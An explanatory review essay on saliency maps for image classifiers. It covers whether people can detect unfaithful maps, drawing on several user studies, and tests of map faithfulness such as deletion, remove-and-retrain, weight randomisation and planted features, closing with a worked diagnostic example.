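*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) models how errors in the input or in a model's parameters affect an explanation. It compares analytical estimates with empirical ones and finds that explanation methods often do not propagate uncertainty reliably.

An analytical estimate of an explanation's uncertainty can be wrong even for a single ReLU. The usual rule multiplies the input error by the rate at which the explanation changes with the input. Suppose the ReLU receives 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, and the explanation is its derivative. The derivative is 1 at 0.1 and stays 1 under small changes to the input, so the rule gives an uncertainty of zero. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the true input is below zero in about 31% of cases, where the derivative is 0. Drawing many possible inputs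 would reveal this, but it requires computing a new explanation for each.

An uncertainty map can also show uncertainty in the model instead of the picture. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) cites Chakraborty and colleagues, who compute saliency maps for the same picture with an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are uncertain, and take the mean and variance at each pixel. Low variance means that the networks assign similar importance to the pixel. If blur prevents the networks from detecting the fish and they all rely on the man instead, the variance will be low on the man.

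## Why wrong maps are hard for people to notice

Zhang and colleagues claim that a wrong saliency map is harder to detect when the network's label is right. They do not argue for this, but there are good reasons to expect it. A correct label gives the viewer no cause for suspicion, and the viewer has no reference map for comparison. The viewer can only judge whether the map looks plausible, which does not show whether it is faithful.

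The claim comes from Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier work, not their experiments. The two papers they cite in the same sentence support its statements about the consequences, which are that users may lose trust or be misled. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, studies how people make decisions when an algorithm's scores are wrong, and does not deal with maps. *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), by Lakkaraju and Bastani, is about misleading explanations, but of an untrustworthy model. The evidence on whether people notice wrong maps has to come from other experiments, including Zhang and colleagues' own.

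### Flagging every map that misses the object

The obvious way to check a saliency map is to see whether it highlights the object. As an invented example, suppose a network has labelled 1,000 photographs correctly and 10% of the maps are unfaithful. Half of the unfaithful maps and a fifth of the faithful ones highlight something other than the object. The example treats each map as either faithful or unfaithful, although faithfulness is a matter of degree.

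| | Misses the object | Covers the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Faithful | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Someone who flags every map that misses the object overlooks half of the unfaithful maps. The overlooked maps would include ones like those with false highlights on a second animal in the experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Only 50 of the 230 flagged maps, about 22%, are unfaithful. The maps that pass the check are not much more reliable than maps in general, since 6.5% of them are unfaithful, compared with 10% of all maps.

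If a share $u$ of all maps is unfaithful, and a share $a$ of the unfaithful maps and $b$ of the faithful ones miss the object, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{u\,a}{u\,a + (1-u)\,b}.$$

This is higher than $u$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$. A network that relies heavily on shortcuts has a high $b$, because its faithful maps highlight watermarks and backgrounds. If half of its faithful maps missed the object, only 10% of the flags would be right, no better than flagging maps at random. The check is therefore least useful for finding unfaithful maps when the network is poor.

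The 180 flags on faithful maps may still be worth having, because some of these maps may reveal a shortcut.

### Rating the maps of blurred photographs

Zhang and colleagues ran two user studies about an imaginary smart camera that blurs its pictures for privacy. They compared three kinds of Grad-CAM map. The reference map came from an ordinary network given the sharp photograph, and the distorted map came from the same network given the blurred one. The corrected map came from a network trained with Debiased-CAM to match the reference map.

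In the first study, 32 online workers each saw ten photographs. For each one, they looked at a sharp version with its label and marked the most important cells on a 5 by 5 grid. They then saw the photograph again, usually blurred, with the reference, corrected and distorted maps side by side, and rated from 1 to 10 how well each map represented the label. For blurred photographs, the reference maps averaged 7.83, the corrected maps 6.00 to 7.21 and the distorted maps 3.05 to 4.98, depending on the blur. One participant called a distorted map "totally off, nothing there is a garbage truck".

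People can evidently recognise a distorted map under these conditions. But they had just seen the sharp photograph, had already decided what mattered in it, and had better maps to compare the distorted one with. A person using such a camera would have none of these advantages.

The second study was closer to real use. Each of 155 participants saw seven photographs, for a total of 1,085 trials. In each trial, they saw a photograph at one level of blur, with the system's label and a single map. They rated how likely each of ten possible labels was, and they rated the map. They then saw the sharp photograph and rated the map again. The system's label was apparently always correct, so an error means that a participant preferred a wrong label to the correct one.

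| Blur | Map | Labelling errors | Map represents the label (out of 10) | Map is helpful (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Distorted | 18.2% | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| Weak | Corrected | 9.5% | 7.7 | 1.56 |
| Strong | Distorted | 20.1% for all maps together | 4.4 | −0.49 |
| Strong | Corrected | 20.1% for all maps together | 6.4 | 0.60 |

Participants gave the ratings in the table before they saw the sharp photograph. Without blur, they made errors in only 1% of trials because they could see what was in the picture. Under strong blur, the picture was so unclear that even good maps did not improve their answers. The map made a difference only under weak blur, where participants made about twice as many errors with the distorted one. They made roughly 22 errors compared with 11, in around 120 trials for each combination of blur and map. The gap of 8.7 percentage points is slightly less than two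 standard errors, so the evidence for it is moderate.

The ratings are evidence against the claim that wrong maps are hard to notice. Participants rated the distorted maps lower even before they saw the sharp photograph, and seeing it widened the gap only slightly, so they did not need a reference map to sense that something was wrong.

Still, 5.6 out of 10 is a middling rating and does not mean that people had identified the map as wrong. The label also helped them by telling them what to look for, and weak blur usually left the object recognisable. More importantly, people noticed that the distorted maps were implausible, but these maps were probably fairly faithful to what the network used in the blurred picture. The study included no maps that looked right but misrepresented the network, the kind that a viewer would have most trouble detecting.

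The participants made more errors with the maps they trusted less, so their doubts did not protect them either. Some may have doubted a correct label because the highlight was in an odd place, while others may have followed the highlight to the wrong object and named it. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Some participants' comments show how little information they had under strong blur. One, who saw a reference map for "French horn", admitted to "flying a bit blind" and accepted the recommendation for lack of anything better. The map was good, but the participant could not have known that. Another thought that a distorted map made a garbage truck easier to see, then noticed in the sharp photograph that the highlight was "in the wrong spot". A third complained that a reference map was "focused on the wrong thing", but took this back on discovering that the picture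 showed a dog. Zhang and colleagues describe these reactions as blind trust and confirmation bias. They do not report how common the reactions were, but the comments show that people can accept a distorted map or reject a good one.

### Learning what a network relies on

People without a reference map might learn from experience what a network's maps should look like, but they would have to work out from many examples what the network relies on. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can do this.

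In one study, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a VGG-16 network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study twelve similar ones and the network's results on them. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly detected one in the other three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the twelve examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

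The participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph per person. Both groups overestimated the network. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, although the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

The paper gives two different sets of figures for how often participants predicted the network's errors. In the results section, they predicted 36.7% of the missed animals and 46.9% of the false alarms, but the conclusion gives 43.8% and 49.2%. The first pair fits the average score of all participants, and the second fits the score of those who saw maps. If that is the explanation, people without maps predicted about 30% of the missed animals and 45% of the false alarms, and both groups scored about 79% on the photographs the network got right. The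 maps would then have helped people predict the network's mistakes but made no difference when it was correct. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design was not suited to comparing these kinds of photograph.

The maps also changed which features people considered. Participants listed features they believed the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants also mentioned the background and colours less often when they had maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and lighting, because no single region can represent them. This would be a particular problem with input errors, because a map made under the wrong white balance can highlight an unexpected object but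 not the white balance itself.

All the photographs in this experiment showed familiar animals, so participants could rely on what they knew about cats and horses. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by using time series, which are curves of values over time. The researchers drew randomly wandering curves and added a peak for class A or a dip for class B at a random place. The rest of the curve had similar peaks and dips, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heat map highlighted the stretch of the curve that had supposedly determined the classification. The researchers used no real AI system, so they could control exactly how correct the highlighting was.

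They divided 200 people into four groups. In one, the highlight covered the correct stretch, apart from a little added noise. In the other three, they shifted the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct stretch. The heat maps otherwise looked the same in all groups, so participants could not detect the shift from colour or sharpness. Participants practised on 20 curves, with feedback after each, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI system had used.

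| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people in the two lowest groups had learned almost nothing. Yet 40% of those with 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct highlighting. People's ratings of the explanations were weakly to moderately related to their scores when the highlighting was fully correct but mostly unrelated when it was not, so a feeling of understanding was least informative for people with wrong explanations.

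Baer and colleagues measured detection only indirectly, because they did not ask participants whether the highlighting was wrong. Their experiment does show that many people can practise with a misleading explanation, get feedback on every answer and still believe they have understood. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors matter. Because every group saw some highlighting, the results also cannot show whether misleading highlighting is worse than none. Photographs also differ from the material in the experiment, because a viewer can at least see when a highlight misses a cat.

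Even with correct highlighting, only 23 of the 51 people in the first group predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes, and just 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The highlighting showed where to look, but participants had to work out for themselves what mattered there.

### Searching for faults in the network

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps that measured how well people performed, and found the most consistent evidence of a benefit when people had to detect a bias or other defect in the network. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one respect, 70% found no effect in at least one respect and 30% found harm. The percentages overlap because many studies reported several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects.

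In two of these studies, by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), participants rated how strongly they would recommend an image classifier for sale. According to Müller, those who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend one that worked normally. But they did not reject the biased classifier completely, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps were of limited value.

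The benefit also depended on the defect. Maps led to more realistic judgments when the network had learned a shortcut, but not when the training labels were wrong, the researchers had reset some of the network's weights, or the pictures were unlike those used in training. In the last three cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and rely on the network's labels alone. This supports the idea that people pay little attention to a map when the label looks right, although it concerns defective networks rather than unfaithful maps.

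A shortcut is easier to spot because its map is faithful and looks odd, as with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but the viewer must still recognise the highlighted feature as suspicious. In about a quarter of the studies that Müller reviewed, researchers had deliberately altered the network or the data to create a bias, and a planted shortcut is probably easier to notice than an unexpected one. Even Lapuschkin and colleagues at first missed the strips of sky above the aeroplanes. Müller also describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2018) in which people sometimes could not tell from the maps whether a network had used the content of a picture or the caption printed on it.

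Müller's review also gives some support to the more specific claim that correct labels make faults harder to notice. In most studies where people judged or predicted what a network was doing, maps were more useful when the network was wrong, and they tended to make no difference or do harm when it was right. One proposed reason is that a map can remind people that a picture they find easy may be hard for the network. This reminder is of little use when the picture is easy for the network too.

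Müller cites interviews by Balayn and colleagues in which even professional developers tended to assume that the features a network used were relevant if its prediction was correct, and irrelevant if it was incorrect. Some also stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem in a few examples. But some developers said that maps had made them aware of bugs behind correct predictions. A correct label makes people less suspicious, but they can still notice faults if they deliberately look for them.

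### Rejecting a right answer and trusting a bad network

A person who misjudges a map might reject a correct prediction because its map looks wrong, as some participants may have done with the blurred photographs, or trust a bad network because its maps look right. Measures that reduce one of these mistakes can easily increase the other.

An experiment with 139 participants illustrates this conflict for single predictions. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed people a photograph, its true label and one explanation of the network's prediction, but not the prediction itself. Participants judged whether the network had been right, which it was half of the time. Each explanation was either one of five types of heat map or a list of the network's confidence scores for its top three labels.

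| Explanation | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 21.6% | 57.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.2% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.9% | 49.6% |
| SHAP | 66.5% | 21.9% |

With Grad-CAM, people rarely rejected correct predictions, but they also accepted most of the wrong ones. With SHAP, they caught most of the wrong predictions but also rejected two thirds of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 60.3% with Grad-CAM and 55.8% with SHAP. The choice of map therefore had a large effect on how willing people were to accept the network's predictions, but a much smaller effect on how accurately they judged them. People were most accurate with plain confidence scores, at 69.8%.

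Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, because users normally see the prediction. They also point out that the scoring can penalise viewers who correctly notice that a network is unreliable. For example, if the map for a horse photograph highlights only the copyright tag, a viewer might reasonably conclude that the network had failed to recognise the horse. The study would count this as a mistake if the network had in fact answered "horse". Labarta and colleagues could not rule out such cases, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in the networks they used.

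The example shows why viewers need to judge the label and the network separately. If a viewer can see that the photograph shows a horse, an odd map is a good reason to investigate the network but not to reject the label. If the viewer cannot check the label, as with a badly blurred photograph or an unfamiliar medical scan, the map may become the main evidence for it, and misjudging the map can lead the viewer to accept a wrong label or reject a correct one.

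Lakkaraju and Bastani studied misplaced trust in the model itself. In their experiment, as summarised by Labarta and colleagues, a model made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race or gender, while its explanation named more acceptable ones such as earlier time in jail. Among the 41 participants, people who saw the misleading explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as people who saw no explanation. The explanations were not saliency maps, and the model was flawed as well as its explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can mislead users and that wrong explanations reduce trust. It supports only the first claim, because the misleading explanation increased trust.

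Other experiments in Müller's review suggest that maps can lead people to rely on an AI system both too much and too little. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more often with the system's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that maps made people worse at classifying manipulated pictures that were already difficult. Müller suspects that people who did not know the objects followed the AI system even when it was wrong.

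Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong maps. According to Müller, medical image studies up to early 2024 usually found that maps did not make doctors more accurate, but only six of the 68 studies used medical images, so the evidence for clinical use was still thin. In one of the six, by Sayres and colleagues (2019), explanations of correct predictions helped experts decide whether a disease was present, but maps could also mislead them into diagnosing disease in normal images. In another study, experienced chess players missed important features that the maps had failed to highlight.

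Simply warning people to distrust odd-looking maps would therefore be poor advice. In the invented example, all 1,000 labels are correct, but 230 of the maps miss the object. Rejecting the labels for those maps would discard 230 right answers. Someone who kept the labels and used the maps to examine the network would have 180 that faithfully show what it used besides the object, mixed with 50 misleading ones that look no different.

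## Tests that tell the causes apart

When a saliency map's highlight misses the object, the map alone doesn't show whether the network learned a shortcut, the saliency method made an error, someone manipulated the picture or the network, or the photograph was bad. Telling these causes apart requires changing something, such as the highlighted pixels, the network's weights, the training data or the photograph, and seeing how the classifier's score or the map changes.

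### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a network used the highlighted pixels, removing them should lower its score. The *deletion test* checks this for a whole map. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, describe the procedure:

1. Rank the regions of the picture by their scores in the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked region and record the network's probability for its original label.
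3. Remove the next region, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probabilities and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell early, so the map ranked the important regions first.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Curves from different networks are hard to compare because one network may be generally more confident than another, so Jeanneret and colleagues rescale them.

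A single suspicious highlight can be checked just by replacing that region and seeing whether the score changes. If the score hardly changes, the network probably did not rely on those pixels. The exception is a network that responds to either of two features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that whichever feature the test removes first will look useless, because the other keeps the score high.

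A falling score is also ambiguous, because a picture with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training set. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the first network failed mainly because they were unlike its training data.

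Their solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and test them on the altered test pictures.
4. Compare their accuracy with the accuracy after removing random pixels. The lower it is, the better the map found the informative pixels.

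Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features in that order without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

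On ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs, the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

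However, the retrained network is a different network and may not rely on the same shortcut. If ROAR removed the highlighted copyright tag from the horse photographs, the new network would learn to recognise the horse itself and accuracy would stay high, so the correct map would get a bad score. Zhou and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until all the redundant features are gone, so they test several levels of pixel removal. But a drop after removing 90% of the pixels still doesn't show which of the redundant features the original network used.

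The retrained network may also pick up clues from the removal itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels are one such clue.

Song, Cha and Seo found that ROAR favours blurry maps in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop). They blurred the maps with standard filters before running the test. The filters used only the map, so they could not add any information about the network (by the data processing inequality). Yet the Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest values did so in 74. For ROAD, a later version of the test meant to reduce such distortions, the counts were 78 and 76. These counts show only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. Grad-CAM maps, which are already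 coarse, showed no clear pattern.

The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, without using a saliency map to choose what to remove. A retrained network still reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single rectangle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with the best methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning variants tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so some of the advantage may come from the shape of the highlighted areas.

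Song and colleagues also prove that a map can improve its ROAR result while losing all information about the network. In a simplified version, each picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. A badly trained network uses only the second pixel. A faithful map marks that pixel, ROAR removes it, and a new network trained on the altered pictures still gets every label right. A program that always marks the first pixel, without examining any network, brings accuracy down to 50%. ROAR therefore gives the program the best possible score and the faithful map the worst, because it measures which pixels contain information about the label, and the network may not use those pixels.

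ROAR can therefore help researchers compare saliency methods if they also report how blurry the maps are, as Song and colleagues recommend. It cannot diagnose a single map, for which replacing the region with realistic content in the original network is more useful, especially with random patches of the same size as a control, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays.

### Randomising the network's weights

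In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They proposed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on the network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first checks whether a method depends on the network's weights by replacing them with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, and recomputing the map after each step. A map that stays the same throughout cannot reflect anything the network has learned. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels. A large network can still memorise them, and the one in the paper reached more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures while doing no better than chance on new ones. If its map resembles that of a properly trained network, the method is insensitive to the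 relationship between pictures and labels.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird remained visible in these maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

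Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond to it most strongly. Correct maps of the trained and random networks would then look alike. To avoid this, they designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so the method passed the test. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish the many existing methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough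 to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A method that returned random noise would score very well, because two noisy patterns have nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, so they benefit from this.

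A faithful map should not change completely when a network's top layers are randomised, because the network keeps some of its old behaviour. Its lower layers still respond to the same parts of the picture, and anything they ignore cannot affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, and random weights connect both to the next layer. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer also carry information past the random weights. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the old ones.

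When Binder and colleagues replaced the top-ranked patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation beat gradient maps, although both did worse in the randomisation test. Several of the researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise holds regardless. The group recommends using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all.

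Failing the test therefore suggests that the method is faulty, provided that the task requires the trained network to look somewhere a random one would not. Passing is only weak evidence that the method is sound, since Grad-CAM passes even though it can highlight areas that the network cannot use. The test also cannot detect shortcuts, manipulated pictures or bad images, because in all those cases the map may still depend on the weights as it should.

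### Planting a decisive feature

Researchers can also test a saliency method on a network when they know in advance which features it uses. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset for this purpose and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. The difficulty is making sure that the network uses the feature planted in the data. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. They found that a network could do well from the animals alone, so a map that highlighted a dog might have been correct.

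They solved this by making the original content useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random, so that the species no longer predicts the label.
2. Alter part of every photograph with one of the labels by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Leave the other photographs as they are.
3. Train a network and keep it only if it labels more than 95% of the test photographs correctly. Without the planted feature, it could do no better than guess.
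4. Measure how much of the map lies in the region $F$ where the alterations occur,

$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The result should be close to 100%.

Of 100 networks, 70 were accurate enough for the test. Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The region covered 40% of the picture on average, so a uniform map would have scored about 40%.

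The methods detected a watermark more often than the absence of one, although a network can use either to choose a label. SHAP did better on watermarks when the alteration was more visible, but the other results showed no consistent trend. SHAP's pattern is a drawback, because people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

The expected 100% may be slightly too strict. A network might recognise an unusually bright patch by comparing it with the surrounding pixels. A faithful map could then highlight those pixels too, but a map that missed a watermark would still be wrong.

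A network trained on random labels is also an artificial case. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting, which gives even more control, but acknowledges that this may appear primitive compared with real data and networks. A method that fails under such simple conditions deserves little trust under harder ones, but one that succeeds isn't guaranteed to find a shortcut in a real dataset. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before examining the real network, in which developers plant the kind of features they are worried about and check that their chosen method finds them.

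### Noisy copies and new photographs

A quick test for manipulated pictures is to add faint noise to several copies, check that the label stays the same and compute a map for each. If someone has manipulated the picture, the highlight may move back towards its original position, as Dombrowski and colleagues found. But random changes also alter ordinary gradient maps considerably, so a useful test compares the suspicious photograph with others like it. The test doesn't detect shortcuts or altered networks, because their maps can be stable under noise.

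A pixel whose score varies between copies may still be important. VarGrad uses this variance as its score and was among the best methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

The most direct test for a faulty image is to photograph the object again with the lens in focus and the white balance corrected. If the highlight moves to the object, one can then blur or discolour the new photograph to match the old one. If the highlight moves back, the image fault explains the misplaced highlight. This second step also helps to rule out manipulation, because a new photograph would lack an attacker's changes too, but ordinary blur would probably not reproduce their effect.

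A second photograph is sometimes impossible, and a second X-ray would expose the patient to more radiation. In these cases, software can measure the quality of the first image. For example, an edge filter responds more weakly to a blurred picture than to a sharp one. But it also responds weakly to a sharp picture of fog, and no measure of sharpness shows whether the network needed the lost detail. There seems to be little research on how well such checks identify the cause of a misplaced highlight.

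### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at answering common questions about a network. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline to the picture, and linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. The theorem assumes that the possible models are moderately varied, which neural networks easily satisfy.

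An example with one pixel shows the kind of problem involved, though it is not the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and take two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5\\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's actual value, so any complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in both cases. But darkening the pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers $f$ to 0.9 and raises $g$ to 1.2. Nobody can predict from the score alone which will happen, but running the model once more with the darker pixel shows the effect.

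Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to describing how a model behaves near a given input, identifying spurious features and finding changes that would lead to a different decision. They do not claim that these maps always fail, and the theorem covers only methods that have both properties. The gradient map, for instance, is not complete, and it does show which way the score moves when a pixel changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem more broadly than Bilodeau and colleagues do, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

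*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that simple scores cannot describe a highly nonlinear model. It presents a different theorem, which shows that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues do suggest a way forward, although *Sum-of-Parts* says they do not. They write that once somebody has defined the question precisely, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better than many complex saliency methods.

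To estimate how often a suspicious corner determines the label, one could replace it in 100 photographs with corners from other photographs and count how many labels change. If none do, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. However, the test requires choosing a region to suspect, and people often fail to think of the right one. A saliency map can still suggest which regions to test, even if it cannot show whether they determine the label.

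### When several methods agree

Maps from different methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. But agreement between maps is only weak evidence that they are faithful, because the methods are not independent.

Some saliency methods are nearly the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for ReLU networks without biases and with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT and a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation give the same result as gradient times input. If all three highlight the corner, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. Methods that use different calculations can also share a weakness. For example, the gradient map, LIME and SHAP can all mark pixels that only cancel noise.

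Developers can also deliberately train a network so that its saliency maps agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control the amount of disagreement during training, to spare users confusion. But if training rewards agreement, agreement no longer gives independent support to any of the maps.

Disagreement between saliency methods can be more informative than agreement. Heo and colleagues altered a VGG-19 to make its Grad-CAM maps misleading, but the change seldom had the same effect on its layer-wise relevance propagation maps. A highlight that appears with only one method is therefore worth investigating, although two methods can also differ because they measure different things.

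### A highlight in the corner

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "tractor", but the Grad-CAM map highlights the lower left corner, which contains gravel and a dealer's logo. The easiest test is to cover the corner with gravel from elsewhere in the photograph, then restore the corner and cover the tractor with a piece of the field.

| Corner covered | Tractor covered | Likely explanation |
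|---|---|---|
| Label changes | Label stays | The network relies on the corner |
| Label stays | Label changes | The tractor is enough without the corner |
| Label stays | Label stays | Either is enough, or the network uses something else |
| Label changes | Label changes | The network needs both, or the patches confuse it |

Covering the corner and the tractor at the same time helps interpret the third result. If the label then changes, each was enough on its own to produce it, and the map is incomplete but not false. Repeating the test with different patches helps interpret the fourth. Recording the scores is also useful, because the corner may contribute to the label without being decisive.

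If the network relies on the corner, the next step is to paste the logo onto photographs of cars and boats. If the network then classifies them as tractors, it has learned a shortcut. If it doesn't, the corner may provide context or help the network correct for lighting.

If covering the corner barely changes the score, the highlight is misleading, and the cause may lie in the picture, the network or the saliency method. If adding faint noise moves the highlight to the tractor, this suggests that someone has altered the picture, and the original camera file would help to confirm it. If the same corner is highlighted in every photograph, the next test is to train a new network of the same design and compute its maps. The original network is suspect if the highlight disappears, but if it remains, the method probably is. Randomising the weights and planting a watermark can then show how far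 to trust the method.

A bad photograph can complicate the diagnosis by exposing a shortcut. Blur might erase the tread of the tyres, so that the network relies on the logo in the corner, which is large enough to stay visible. Covering the logo would then change the label in the blurred photograph but not in a sharp one, and both the image and the network would need correcting.

The table shows the expected result of each test if only one cause is present. A dash means the test does not help with that cause.

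| Test | Shortcut | Faulty method | Altered picture | Altered network | Bad image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the corner | Score falls | Little change | Little change | Little change | Score may fall, but less in a good photograph |
| Remove and retrain | – | No better than random pixels | – | – | – |
| Randomise the weights | – | Highlight stays, if the method ignores the weights | – | – | – |
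| Plant a known feature | Shows whether the method can find one | Map misses the feature | – | – | – |
| Add faint noise | Highlight stays | Speckle changes, steady errors stay | Highlight often moves | Highlight can stay | Highlight usually stays |
| Take a new photograph | Highlight stays, if the cue is in the scene | Highlight stays | Highlight moves | Highlight stays | Highlight moves to the object |
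| Train a fresh network | Highlight usually returns | Highlight usually returns | May move | Highlight disappears | Highlight usually returns |
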